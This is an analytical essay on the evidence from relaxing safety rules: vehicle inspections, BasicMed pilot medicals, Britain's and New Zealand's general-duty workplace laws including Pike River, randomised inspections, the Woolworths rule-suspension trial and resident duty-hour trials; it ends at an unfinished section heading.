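Texas ended safety inspections for non-commercial vehicles in January 2025 but kept emissions tests in the counties that had them. The change affects far more cars than New Jersey's did, so it should eventually allow a better test. The crash figures for 2025 alone will not be enough, because a car that passed its annual inspection in December 2024 would not have needed another until the end of 2025, and so many Texan cars were still recently inspected for much of that year. Researchers will also have to separate an effect of a few percent at most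 from ordinary changes in traffic and driving.

New Hampshire also voted to end its inspections, but by early February 2026 a federal judge had blocked the repeal. The challenge was about air pollution, so the order is not evidence that the repeal would have made the roads more dangerous. The state had not shown that emissions would fall, and it lacked federal approval for the change.

Vermont lawmakers discussing a bill on car inspections in 2026 asked whether other states had moved from annual checks to checks every two years. West Virginia had done so in 2024. Researchers who looked into the question for Vermont found no state that had made its safety inspections stricter.

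Less frequent inspections cost less and keep some outside control over neglectful owners. Another compromise is to inspect only old cars. Norway's Institute of Transport Economics favoured starting inspections when cars are 12 years old instead of four, newsinenglish.no reported. Defects become more common with age, so the idea is reasonable, but the Danish data do not support it because inspections there had no greater effect for older cars than for newer ones.

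### What BasicMed replaced

Private pilots in the United States traditionally needed at least a third-class medical certificate from the FAA. In 2016 Congress ordered an alternative, BasicMed, which took effect on 1 May 2017. Pilots using BasicMed have a physical examination by an ordinary doctor and take an online medical course. AOPA, the main lobby for private pilots, says that they must repeat the course every other year and that nearly 80,000 pilots have qualified.

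BasicMed is therefore only partly self-certification. The FAA gave up its own medical review, but a doctor still sees the pilot. BasicMed also has binding limits. In the programme's first years, pilots could fly only aircraft authorised to carry at most six people and weighing no more than 6,000 pounds at take-off. They had to stay below 18,000 feet and 250 knots, and they could not fly for pay.

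In the FAA study *Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots*, Mills and Greenhaw (2021) compared 28,904 BasicMed pilots with 95,305 pilots with third-class medical certificates over the period from May 2017 to the end of 2019.

| | BasicMed | Third-class certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents (fatal accidents) | 190 (41) | 486 (95) |
| Accidents per 1,000 records | 6.6 | 4.4 |
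| Accidents per 1,000 pilot-years | 3.65 | 3.62 |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 1.6 | 1.4 |

BasicMed and third-class pilots differ significantly only in accidents per 1,000 records, and that measure is misleading. The average BasicMed record covers about 1.8 years of flying and the average third-class record about 1.2, so BasicMed pilots had more time to have an accident. Some third-class pilots also appear twice because they had two examinations. The two groups have almost the same number of accidents per year and per flight hour.

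Flight hours are the best measure of exposure, but nobody recorded them directly. Mills and Greenhaw estimated them from the hours pilots reported flying in the six months before their last FAA examination. For a BasicMed pilot, that examination could have been several years earlier. If these pilots had since cut back on flying, their true accident rate per hour was higher than the estimate.

The FAA's report to Congress also found no difference in accident risk through 2019, according to AVweb's *FAA Report Says BasicMed Hasn’t Raised Accident Risk*.

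### How large a difference the study could have missed

The number of accidents in each group determines how small a difference a study can detect. If the groups have a and b accidents, the smallest ratio of accident rates that a study would find significant four times out of five is roughly:

exp(2.8 × √(1/a + 1/b))

With 190 and 486 accidents, this gives a ratio of 1.27, so the study would probably have detected an effect only if BasicMed had raised the accident rate by about 27 percent or more. With 41 and 95 fatal accidents, the ratio is 1.69, which means an increase of about 69 percent. Mills and Greenhaw also adjusted for age, sex, experience, flight hours and medical waivers. After that adjustment, the margin of error for BasicMed ran from 9 percent lower odds of an accident to 30 percent higher. For fatal accidents, it ran from 28 percent lower odds to 55 percent higher.

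Even these figures overstate how much the study can show about medical checks. Investigators named a pre-existing medical condition as a cause in none of the 601 accidents with a final report, 206 of which involved BasicMed pilots. With no cases in 206, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of BasicMed pilots' accidents with such a cause is 3/206, or about 1.5 percent. If BasicMed had doubled the number of medical accidents from that level, total accidents would have risen by only about 1.5 percent.

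In a later FAA analysis, *Determining if there is a medical vs. human factors/experience risk tradeoff*, Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023) tried to count medical accidents separately. They found two among BasicMed pilots and 15 among third-class pilots from 2017 to 2019, or about 0.3 and 0.4 per million flight hours. But one more case would have raised the BasicMed rate by half, and they had to assume that BasicMed pilots flew as much as third-class pilots of the same age.

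Health also worsens with time. Half of the BasicMed pilots who had an accident had passed an FAA examination less than about three years before, and some third-class certificates last for five years. Missing an FAA examination in 2022 could not affect accidents in 2019, so Mills and Greenhaw recommended repeating the study as the gap since the last examination grows.

### Who chooses BasicMed

Pilots who expect trouble at an FAA medical examination have the most to gain from avoiding it. The median BasicMed pilot was 67 years old, ten years older than the median third-class pilot. At their last FAA examination, 28 percent of BasicMed pilots and 11 percent of third-class pilots had needed a special issuance, a waiver for pilots who do not meet the medical standards.

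They were also more experienced, with a median of 820 flight hours compared with 384. Experience may prevent enough ordinary accidents to hide a small increase in medical ones. Waivers are not clearly a sign of danger. In *The U.S. Experience with Special Issuance Waivers*, Mills and Davis (2018) found that the odds of an accident were 8.7 percent lower after third-class examinations that ended in a waiver than after those that did not. But pilots with a waiver have been through extra medical review, so this is weak evidence about people with the same illnesses and no review.

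BasicMed pilots also seem to fly differently. Homebuilt aircraft were involved in 28 percent of their accidents, compared with 12 percent among third-class pilots, and they less often had a second pilot on board. Among pilots in their fifties, those with BasicMed had 2.3 times the odds of a fatal accident, the one worrying result by age. The differences in flying could explain this, since 38 percent of the BasicMed accidents in that age group involved homebuilt aircraft. The result also rests on 26 accidents and is no longer statistically significant if one BasicMed accident is removed. Among pilots in their seventies, those with BasicMed had fewer accidents per year than those with a certificate.

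The study is therefore fairly good evidence that BasicMed did not attract pilots who crash much more often than others, but it cannot show whether the FAA's medical review prevents accidents.

### Sport pilots and their aircraft

Sport pilots, who may fly only small and simple aircraft, can use a driving licence instead of a medical examination, and they judge for themselves whether they are well enough to fly. This is much closer to pure self-restraint than BasicMed is, and the evidence on it is less reassuring.

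Mills and Greenhaw describe two studies from 2016. Mills and DeJohn found 29.8 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in light sport aircraft, compared with 12.7 in general aviation aircraft. Ricaurte and colleagues compared autopsies of pilots who had died in accidents and found severe pre-existing disease in 59 percent of sport pilots and 25 percent of pilots with a third-class medical certificate.

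The accident rates compare aircraft rather than pilots. A very light aircraft may be harder to control in gusts or on landing, whoever flies it. Pilots with a medical certificate can also fly light sport aircraft, so some of these accidents may not have involved sport pilots. Neither study could allow for other differences between the groups, such as age or experience.

The autopsies are better evidence that people with serious illnesses fly when nobody examines them than that these illnesses cause crashes, since a pilot with heart disease may have crashed for another reason. Healthy people also have less reason to choose a licence that doesn't require a medical, so part of the difference would exist even if sport pilots judged their own fitness well.

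A fairer comparison would look at pilots with and without a medical who fly the same type of aircraft. This may become easier because in 2025 the FAA widened the range of aircraft that sport pilots, who do not need a medical, may fly. The change also lets them fly larger aircraft, in which a pilot's sudden illness could do more harm to other people.

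## General duties in place of detailed workplace rules in Britain and New Zealand

An employer who misjudges a danger at work mostly puts other people at risk, unlike a sport pilot who misjudges his own health. Even so, Britain in 1974 and New Zealand in 1992 moved away from detailed safety law and relied more on a general duty to keep workers safe. Deaths from work accidents in Britain have since fallen by about four fifths, though they had already been falling for decades. In New Zealand, an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men in 2010. The official inquiry found that the country had adopted the general duty without much of the regulation, guidance and inspection that should have supported it.

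### Why Robens wanted less law

In 1970 the British government asked a committee led by Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review safety at work. About 1,000 people a year were killed at work. In its 1972 report, the committee called apathy the most important single reason for accidents (report reprinted in Payne, 2018, *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*).

Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of supporting rules regulated safety at the time. The committee believed that so much law had led managers and workers to treat safety as the government's job. More rules would only strengthen that habit, and inspectors could never visit hundreds of thousands of workplaces often enough to make up for it. The committee therefore thought the main responsibility should lie with the people who create the risks and those who work with them.

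Detailed rules also went out of date. Regulations from 1902 on making felt hats were still in force, and those for chemical works dated from 1922, long before the modern petrochemical industry. According to *Why Robens?* (Ashton, 2022), a new regulation took an average of five years from first draft to enactment. Meanwhile, about five million people worked in places that no safety statute covered, including schools and hospitals.

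The committee gave the example of Dudgeons Wharf in London, where a contractor was demolishing oil tanks. A factory inspector who visited wasn't sure whether factory law or construction law applied, and his office had still not settled the question two weeks later, when a tank exploded. The committee complained that the system made inspectors ask which law applied before they asked who could best advise on the danger, though it did not claim that the delay caused the accident.

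### How strong the committee's evidence was

The committee's best figures came from a 1966 survey in which factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months. The inspectors attributed only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches of the regulations. They thought more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

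A guard that keeps hands out of a press leaves no accident to count, so the survey can't show how many accidents the existing rules prevented. The accidents that still happen are mostly ones that the rules don't cover. The Chief Inspector of Factories had written in 1969 that physical safeguards by then prevented a very large number of accidents. The survey therefore supports adding training and good management more than it supports removing guards.

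The committee did not measure apathy or test whether detailed law caused it. It also offered another explanation for apathy, that people don't learn from serious accidents because they so rarely experience them. If that is the cause, repealing rules will not cure apathy. The committee visited a firm whose directors took an active interest in safety and whose accident rate was about a fifth of its industry's average, but such a firm probably differed from its competitors in other ways. Experiments that suspend a company's own rules, as some supermarkets and hospitals have since tried, would have been a better test.

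The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, at first opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty, and wanted more inspectors and higher fines. The Labour peer Lady Summerskill warned that the Robens report would delight irresponsible employers, according to Esbester. Robens was a controversial chairman because he had run the Coal Board in 1966, when one of its waste tips slid onto the village of Aberfan, and the inquiry had criticised him severely. But the TUC and the employers' federation eventually wrote a joint letter urging the government to legislate quickly. Sirrs (2015), in *Accidents and Apathy*, argues that self-regulation was highly convincing at the time from a political and regulatory point of view. This helps explain why Britain adopted it, but doesn't show whether it works.

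### What the 1974 Act put in place

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to protect workers so far as is reasonably practicable. Under British case law, this means taking a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If the state prosecutes, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

Several other provisions support this duty:

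- Approved codes of practice describe how to comply. A firm may use a different method, but if it is prosecuted, it must show that it met the legal requirement in that other way.
- Employers must have a written safety policy, a recommendation of the committee that became section 2(3) of the Act, as History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* notes.
- Unions can appoint safety representatives, and employers must consult them.
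- Inspectors can order a firm to correct a fault by a certain date, or stop dangerous work at once, without going to court first.

Inspectors' power to issue notices matters because the general duty is only a standard. A notice turns it into a specific rule for one workplace before an accident happens. The committee had recommended such notices because prosecution was too slow to correct known faults. It wanted to keep criminal charges mainly for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences.

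The Act also left the old regulations in force until new regulations and codes replaced them, and it required the replacements to maintain or improve standards. Britain reduced the detail in its rules gradually, kept the sanctions and gave inspectors stronger powers, rather than simply trusting employers.

### Deaths at work since 1974

Work accidents killed 651 people in Britain in 1974 and 135 in 2023, according to the BBC's *How 1960s tragedies triggered a life-saving law*. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, counted 126 deaths in 2025/26 (HSE, 2026). The death rate per worker is still trending down over the long term, but the decline has slowed in recent years, according to *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026).

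The Act can't take all the credit. Manufacturing has declined, and more people work in offices, where fatal accidents are rare. Deaths were also falling long before 1974. In British factories, the yearly rate had dropped from 17.5 deaths per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s. If deaths at work had continued to fall at that pace for the 49 years after 1974, the number in 2023 would have been:

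651 × (4.5 / 17.5)^(49/60) ≈ 215

On that assumption, more than four fifths of the fall would have happened without the Act. This estimate is rough because it applies an old trend in factory death rates to the number of deaths in all kinds of work. The committee saw no clear trend in the 1960s and feared that progress had stopped. If it had, the Act may deserve much more credit. The size of the effect remains unknown because nobody can observe what would have happened under the old law.

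The BBC reports that a former chief statistician of the regulator credits Robens and the Act with part of the improvement. The University of Portsmouth's *The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act is 50* also describes the law as a cause, but not the only one. The TUC's *Trade unions mark 50 years of life-saving legislation* makes a larger claim, estimating at least 14,000 fewer deaths since 1974. The TUC added up how far each year's deaths were below 600, so its total counts deaths avoided for any reason, including safer machines and closed factories. However, the official count has included the self-employed only since 1981, so the recorded fall probably understates the real one.

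Accident figures also leave out most of the harm from dangerous substances. In 2024, 2,146 people in Britain died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. That is 17 times the number of workers killed in accidents in 2025/26. The disease takes decades to develop, so these deaths are weak evidence of how well employers manage risks today. But they show that an employer can expose workers to a fatal danger for decades without seeing anyone fall ill.

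### How New Zealand lost its mining rules

New Zealand's Health and Safety in Employment Act 1992 followed the British model and required employers to "take all practicable steps" to keep workers safe. Unlike Britain, New Zealand repealed its regulations when the Act came into force. According to the Pike River Royal Commission's *Proposals for reform*, this removed special mining safeguards developed after earlier disasters and left mine operators and inspectors facing uncertainty.

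New mining regulations came only after some years. Those issued in 1999 set detailed requirements on methane, the explosive gas that coal seams release. But many of the regulations required employers only to take all practicable steps to comply, and this applied even to the rule that a mine have a second way out. The commission thought this wording suited a general duty but not a mandatory safeguard.

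The government never issued approved codes of practice for underground coal mining. The industry association wrote some guidance, but the Department of Labour, which administered the Act, did not endorse it. Workers had also lost the union check inspectors who once examined mines for them.

By 2010 the department had only two mining inspectors for the whole country, and they also covered quarries and other mines. They had no training in auditing a company's safety system and no specialist help with electrical equipment. Following departmental policy, they preferred to negotiate agreements with mining companies rather than use their stronger powers. In February 2010 an internal group warned senior officials that the inspectorate lacked capacity and that another mining disaster was possible. It asked for a third inspector, but the request was not approved.

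Safety enforcement was thin outside mining too. In 2009–10 New Zealand had 0.8 general field inspectors per 10,000 employees, while the Australian state with the fewest had almost 20 percent more. The Pike River Royal Commission's *Major change is required* puts New Zealand's annual government spending at about 19 Australian dollars per employee, compared with an Australian average of 30. The department had come to believe that it had less responsibility because employers had the primary responsibility, although the Act required it to give guidance and take all reasonable steps to ensure compliance.

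### The explosion at Pike River

Pike River Coal was a new company that had never run an underground coal mine. It obtained its permit without officials examining its initial plans for meeting safety requirements. The site's geology was difficult. The company had first expected to produce up to 1.3 million tonnes of coal a year, but by October 2010 it forecast only 320,000 to 360,000 tonnes for the period to June 2011. It had begun cutting coal with high-pressure water jets, a method that requires specialised equipment and training.

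Methane explodes when it makes up roughly 5 to 15 percent of the air, so a mine needs enough ventilation to keep it well below that range. The commission counted 21 reports of methane at explosive levels in the 48 days before the disaster, and 27 more of lower but potentially dangerous levels. The company had also placed its main ventilation fan underground, where an explosion could disable it. Some staff and a consultant had objected.

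On the afternoon of 19 November 2010, methane in the mine exploded. Two men escaped and 29 died. The blast disabled the main fan. More explosions followed over the next nine days, and the company had no means of sealing the mine quickly, so responders had to use shipping containers as an airlock. The commission could not establish with certainty what had ignited the gas.

The royal commission on the Pike River mine disaster concluded that the directors and managers had paid too little attention to safety in their drive to produce coal. They should have stopped mining until they could manage the risks, and if they did not, the department should have made them stop. The company had plenty of warning from its gas readings. But stopping would have delayed income it badly needed, and no outside authority was making it stop.

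### What the commission blamed

The commission judged the 1992 Act to be "generally fit for purpose" and considered the move towards more self-management by employers appropriate. The failures were mainly in how the country implemented and administered the law. The mining regulations were inadequate, the codes were missing, and the inspectorate had lost its capacity and focus.

The commission wanted two parts of the Act strengthened. The Act placed general duties on employers and managers but none on directors, and it gave workers too small a role. The commission wanted trained worker representatives and union check inspectors to be able to stop work when miners were in immediate danger. Some mining companies opposed this.

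Many of its other proposals were specific rules, including a ban on placing main fans underground in coal mines, a requirement for each mine to have a ventilation officer, and minimum standards for gas monitoring. Inspectors would also have to assess a company's plans for its main hazards before operations could start. A general duty would remain, but mine operators would no longer decide whether these precautions were practicable.

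The Robens committee had expected regulations and codes to give more detailed guidance for industries such as mining, and had recommended worker participation and a separate, professional regulator. Pike River is therefore evidence against a general duty without this support, and much weaker evidence against the Robens model as a whole. Defenders of the model could blame missing support after any disaster, but the commission had a working example in Queensland and New South Wales. Both had kept their mining rules and enforcement up to date, and the commission regarded them as best practice, although Queensland had improved its emergency planning only after a disaster at its Moura No. 2 mine.

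### What one disaster can prove

The inquiry could show that the company kept mining despite warnings, including repeated dangerous gas readings, and that the regulator was too weak to intervene effectively. It could not prove that a third inspector would have closed the mine. Nor could it show that better regulations would have been enough, since the company had not stopped mining after those warnings.

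One disaster also provides little evidence of how often such weak supervision ends in catastrophe. Suppose New Zealand had five underground coal mines throughout the 18 years from 1992 to 2010, a total of 90 mine-years. A single disaster in that time would be consistent with a true rate from about one in 3,600 mine-years to one in 16. Better supervision might therefore prevent one disaster every few years across the industry, or one every few centuries.

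The department's strategy relied on ordinary injury statistics, but counts of cuts, falls and strained backs don't show whether methane is building up. The commission wanted regulators to collect information on preventive measures and dangerous near misses instead. Across all industries, New Zealand's rate of injuries and deaths at work was about a third higher than Australia's. This is only weak support for the commission, because the two countries have different mixes of industries, which may explain part of the gap.

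### What a random inspection adds

Better evidence on inspections comes from the United States. Inspectors often visit workplaces after an accident or complaint, so inspected firms tend to be more dangerous than others, and regression to the mean can make a visit look more useful than it was. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can therefore be highly inaccurate.

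California's safety agency, however, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared how injuries changed over time at 409 of these workplaces and at 409 similar ones that had been eligible for a random inspection but not selected.

Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower costs for workers' compensation insurance. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, jobs, wages or firms' chances of survival. Levine also said that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, but that estimate extrapolates from 409 Californian workplaces to many others.

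Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found a similar effect in a federal programme that also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9 percent. This makes the first result less likely to be a fluke, although both results come from the same researchers. They also estimated that the agency could prevent more than twice as many injuries if it chose workplaces using a better forecast of where inspections would help most.

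These results weaken Robens's case for scepticism about inspection but don't refute it. A visit reduces injuries, but inspectors can reach only a small share of firms. If they visit 2 percent of workplaces a year and each visit reduces injuries by 9 percent for five years, about a tenth of workplaces benefit at any time, and total injuries fall by only about 0.9 percent. An inspectorate may also prevent injuries at firms it never visits, because those firms know an inspector could come. The trials can't measure that effect, since both groups could face other inspections.

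Both studies measured the value of a check. The law was the same for both groups, so neither study tested what happens if a country replaces detailed rules with a general duty. Both counted common injuries, so they cannot show how many mine explosions an inspectorate prevents.

### New Zealand's reforms after Pike River

New Zealand's government set up a specialist unit for mining and petroleum in 2011. In 2012 it announced an extra NZ$37 million over four years for the regulator, to increase the number of field inspectors from 148 to 180. In 2013 it issued new mining regulations, and a separate agency, WorkSafe New Zealand, took over as regulator that December. The Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 replaced the 1992 law and gave directors and other senior officers a duty to make sure their business met its obligations.

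In July 2026 Parliament changed that Act again. According to WorkSafe New Zealand's *Changes to the health and safety law* (2026), the amendments take effect on 1 April 2027. They apply differently to small and large firms:

- Firms with fewer than 20 workers will have to manage only "critical risks", the ones likely to cause the most serious harm. They must still provide basic facilities such as lighting, washing facilities and first aid.
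- Larger firms will still have to manage all risks but must put critical ones first.

*Retail NZ applauds new H&S bill* (Kelly, 2026) explains that critical risks include any hazard likely to cause death, a notifiable injury or illness, or an occupational disease, and hazards covered by certain listed regulations. The law also narrows the duties of company officers and strengthens codes of practice. A firm that follows an approved code will count as complying with the Act on the matters the code covers. Industry, worker and employer organisations will be able to draft codes for the minister's approval.

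These changes reduce what small firms must do, but they are not a repeat of 1992. Methane in a coal mine is plainly a critical risk, and Pike River was far too large to qualify as a small firm. The stronger role for codes also responds to one of the failures the commission identified. The narrower duties for officers are harder to reconcile with its report, because the commission wanted directors to take more responsibility for safety.

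### The dispute over the 2026 law

Brooke van Velden, the minister responsible, argued that the old system was confusing and distracted businesses from the risks that matter. In the New Zealand Government's *Major overhaul to health and safety laws passes final reading* (2026), she said clearer priorities would protect workers better and free resources for other uses. The employers' group BusinessNZ said small firms wanted to keep people safe but struggled to apply complex rules in low-risk workplaces. Its *Health and safety reforms put the focus where it belongs* (2026) also says every business keeps a clear duty of care. That is true, but small firms' core duty will cover fewer risks.

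Some employers opposed the exemption, as did unions. The New Zealand Institute of Safety Management's *Workforce Safety* (2026) describes a joint letter from safety professionals, business leaders and the national union federation, sent while the bill was in committee. The signatories supported reducing unnecessary paperwork, but said the exemption would remove protections for more than 90 percent of businesses and a quarter of the workforce, even though small firms are generally less safe than large ones. They wanted the government to help small firms manage their risks instead of excusing them from doing so.

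The Employers and Manufacturers Association (EMA) supported the general direction of the bill but objected that a firm's size does not affect its risks. EMA (2026) pointed out that strains, sprains and back injuries are the most common injuries at work and would not count as critical. Small injuries and near misses can reveal a more serious danger, so a firm that stops recording them may miss a warning. The change may still help a small shop that now spends its limited time on paperwork about trivial hazards, but only if the owner uses the time saved to deal with larger risks.

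The joint letter also warned that codes could lock in outdated methods, because a firm that follows one has little reason to do better. Robens had made the same complaint about detailed regulations. British codes are less likely to have this effect, because an employer who follows one has not necessarily met the general duty. The New Zealand version gives firms more certainty, but its codes must be updated often to keep it safe.

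The union federation, NZCTU (2026), said the law gave too little priority to violence, stress, fatigue and strain injuries. Its petition against the bill, co-sponsored by two Pike River campaigners, collected more than 12,000 signatures in a fortnight. The federation credits this pressure with delaying the start date until after the November election, and it planned to ask the next government to repeal the law. The governing coalition that passed the law was on course for 67 of 131 seats in the preliminary count on 7 November (李, 2026, *新西蘭大選* ["New Zealand Election"], a Hong Kong news report), so repeal looks unlikely if that majority holds.

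Researchers may eventually be able to test the effect of the lighter duties by comparing injuries in firms just below and just above the 20-worker threshold, before and after April 2027. Some firms might avoid hiring a twentieth worker to keep the lighter duties, which would make the two groups less alike. Small firms might also record fewer minor injuries once they no longer have to manage the risks behind them, so compensation claims would probably be a better measure than the firms' own records.

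## Supermarket and hospital trials that suspended the rules

A few experiments have suspended a rule in some workplaces and kept it in others for comparison. An Australian supermarket chain tested its own safety procedures this way in 2015. American hospitals did the same between 2014 and 2016 with the limits on how long trainee doctors may work without a break. The supermarket trial was too small to show much about injuries. The hospital trials were far larger and found no clear rise in deaths or complications, but the doctors were still limited to 80 hours a week.

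### What Woolworths took away

Woolworths' safety figures had not improved for five years and had begun to get worse. Its Queensland head office and the Safety Science Innovation Lab at Griffith University set up a project to find out what happens when a company removes its safety rules. Oberg describes the results in *The Woolworths Project*. She led the research as a doctoral student, on a scholarship that Woolworths paid for.

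In a pilot, the researchers surveyed seven stores in south-east Queensland to learn how they worked and whether staff would support a trial. The main trial ran for 12 months from September 2015 in 30 stores, ten in each of three groups:

- Control stores kept all of the company's procedures.
- "Local ownership" stores dropped every safety procedure and rule that state or federal law did not require.
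- "Ownership and engagement" stores dropped the same rules, but also took part in three workshops on managing safety and had help with the change.

The main thing the released stores dropped was the "safety pack", a monthly bundle of department checklists, topics for staff talks and legal requirements such as fire evacuation. Nineteen of the 20 stopped using it. All 20 stores still had to report incidents, accidents and hazards by law, and the company kept its general duty to protect workers.

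The researchers collected 546 staff surveys, observed people at work 270 times and compared the company's injury records for the trial year with the previous year's. They also emailed every store manager each week for eight months with questions about hazards, incidents and safety management, so someone was still asking about safety even in the stores whose rules were suspended.

### Dekker's case against safety paperwork

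The idea came from Sidney Dekker, the professor who founded the Griffith lab and supervised the project. He argues that companies used to rely on competent managers close to the work to know they were safe, but now rely on paperwork, and that accidents still happen.

In the project's version of the argument, companies add another procedure to close every gap that could lead to an accident. The procedures become so complicated that staff either cannot get their work done or ignore the system to do it. Managers spend their time collecting dates and signatures, and workers stop looking for danger themselves. A common answer from Woolworths staff was "I just follow the rules and do what I'm told." Dekker would let the people who do the work make the decisions, since they see the hazards first and nobody goes to work to get hurt.

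That last point doesn't cover everyone a supermarket can injure. A shelf stacker has good reason not to cut his own hand, but less reason to worry about a wet floor two aisles away. Lifting boxes badly can also damage his back long before it hurts.

Local judgement is also of little use if the store cannot act on it. One manager reported a leaking refrigerated cabinet on a Friday and again on the Sunday and Monday. Staff watched the water but had no power to get the cabinet repaired. A customer slipped on Monday night, and the technician came on Tuesday.

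### What changed in the stores

The surveys and interviews mostly supported Dekker. Staff in the released stores rated their managers higher for giving people responsibility and building their skills. Many managers said they now talked with staff about safety instead of chasing them for signatures. They also said head office dealt with their requests faster. One store that had complained about badly made box cutters got to try different knives.

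Staff in the stores with workshops felt significantly more in control of safety than staff in either of the other groups. Removing the rules was evidently not enough on its own to produce that feeling.

Lost-time injuries, which keep somebody off work, followed a similar pattern. They fell significantly in the stores with workshops, but Oberg reports no such fall in the stores that dropped the rules without workshops. No group had the workshops and kept the rules, so the workshops and the extra help could explain the whole improvement, which makes the trial better evidence for training managers than for abolishing checklists.

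### Why the injury result is weak

Ten stores have few serious injuries. A chart in the project report shows lost-time injuries on a scale that stops at three, which suggests that the average store had fewer than three a year. Suppose the ten stores with workshops had 20 in total in the first year. Two such counts typically differ by about six by chance alone, so the second year's count would have to be nine or fewer for the drop to be convincing.

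If the changes had no effect, a fall as large as the one in these stores would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. But the trial had three groups, and the probability that at least one would show a fall this large by chance is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9 percent. In a trial this small, only a large fall can reach significance, so the true effect is probably smaller than the measured one.

Oberg does not say how she and her colleagues assigned stores to the groups. The lists of stores suggest that each group came from a different part of greater Brisbane, with most of the workshop stores in the outer suburbs. If so, the trial compares three areas, and a new regional manager or a staffing change in one of them could produce the same result.

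Oberg answers two other objections. The first is that people may have been more careful because researchers were watching them. She replies that all 30 stores had the same research activities, so all should have improved. But only one group had the workshops, which gave it a good deal of extra attention. The second is that stores may have stopped reporting injuries. Oberg calls this plausible but saw no noticeable change in reporting. Stores did have a motive to underreport, however, since someone at the stores complained in a comment that injuries counted against bonuses. She concludes that the changes probably caused the fall in injuries, though she cannot prove it.

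Supermarkets are also fairly safe, and the worst accidents there are rare. In the Northern Territory, a truck driver leaving a Woolworths loading dock ran over and killed a man he had not seen. The company later undertook to upgrade the loading docks of all its stores in the territory, according to NT WorkSafe's *Woolworths Group Limited*. The accident was unrelated to the trial, but a trial of this size would miss this kind of harm. Even a year without a death in all 20 released stores would not rule out a rate of 0.15 deaths per store a year, or 150 deaths a year in a chain of 1,000 stores.

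A year may also be too short to show whether the effect lasts. Accidents at the Kaden junction in Drachten were low for two years after the traffic signals were removed and then rose again, and the supermarket staff's new enthusiasm could similarly fade. The injury result comes from a report written for the company rather than a peer-reviewed article.

Oberg recommended smaller changes than the experiment had tested. She advised Woolworths to shorten the safety pack, move its administrative and legal parts into the audit that managers already did themselves, and offer the workshops more widely.

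### How American hospitals came to limit shifts

After medical school, American doctors train in a hospital as residents, and first-year residents are called interns. Shifts of 30 hours were once common. They became a public issue in 1984, and after the case of a patient named Libby Zion, New York State became the first to regulate them. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which oversees residents' training, followed in 2003. It limited residents nationwide to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and to shifts of 24 hours plus four for handing over patients. This history comes from *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, a summary of one trial's plan. The European Union is stricter and limits trainee doctors to 48 hours a week.

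In 2011 the ACGME went further and limited interns to 16 hours at a stretch. Tired doctors make mistakes, but shorter shifts mean that patients pass from one doctor to another more often, and information can get lost each time. Two large trials therefore tested whether hospitals could do without the shift limits.

### FIRST and iCOMPARE

The FIRST trial randomly assigned 118 surgical training programmes to keep the ACGME's duty-hour rules or follow more flexible ones in the academic year 2014–15, according to AHRQ PSNet's *National cluster-randomized trial of duty-hour flexibility in surgical training* (2017). A year later, the iCOMPARE trial did the same with 63 internal medicine programmes, as Silber, Bellini and colleagues report in *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (2019). Both trials randomised whole programmes because the residents in a hospital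 share one rota.

The flexible programmes in iCOMPARE had no limit on shift length and no required time off between shifts, according to Penn LDI's *Do Longer Shifts Affect Residents’ Sleep or Patient Safety?*. Residents in every programme were still limited to 80 hours a week. They also had to have a day off each week and could be on call no more than one night in three, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The researchers left out New York's programmes because the ACGME could waive its own rules but not state law.

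| Outcome within 30 days | Flexible rules | Standard rules |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST: death or serious complication after surgery | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| iCOMPARE: death, year before the trial | 12.6% | 12.7% |
| iCOMPARE: death, trial year | 12.5% | 12.2% |

The surgical trial, FIRST, had a reassuring result. It covered 138,691 patients and estimated that the odds of death or a serious complication under flexible rules were between 13 percent lower and 6 percent higher. But surgical interns spend most of their time outside the operating theatre, so complications after operations may be a poor measure of the work they do when they are most tired.

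Because a small trial can easily miss a real difference, the iCOMPARE researchers used a stricter test, called non-inferiority. Before the trial, they set the largest increase in the death rate they would tolerate at one percentage point, or one extra death for every 100 patients. They would call the flexible rules "non-inferior" only if the data ruled out a larger increase. The patients were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65, so their death rate was high.

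The death rate fell by 0.1 percentage points in the flexible programmes and by 0.5 points in the standard ones, a difference of about 0.4 points that could be due to chance. The upper bound on the difference was 0.93 points, just inside the margin. Readmissions within seven days also met the test, but the trial could not rule out an increase beyond the margin in readmissions within 30 days or in unusually long hospital stays.

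Landrigan and Czeisler (2019), in *Patient Safety under Flexible and Standard Duty-Hour Rules*, objected that a margin allowing deaths to rise from 12.5 to 13.5 percent was unreasonable. Their objection has merit, because most of these patients die of their illness, however alert the doctor is. If medical errors contributed to a tenth of the deaths, or 1.25 points, a rise of one point would mean 80 percent more deaths involving errors, yet the flexible rules would still count as acceptable. Halving the margin, however, would have required about four times as many programmes. The trial is good evidence that flexible rules don't cause a disastrous rise in deaths, but it provides little evidence about whether they cause a moderate increase in fatal mistakes.

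Both trials also let each programme decide how to use its freedom. A director with a waiver could keep short shifts, so the trials measured the effect of permitting long shifts, which may be smaller than the effect of working them.

### What the flexible rules did to the doctors

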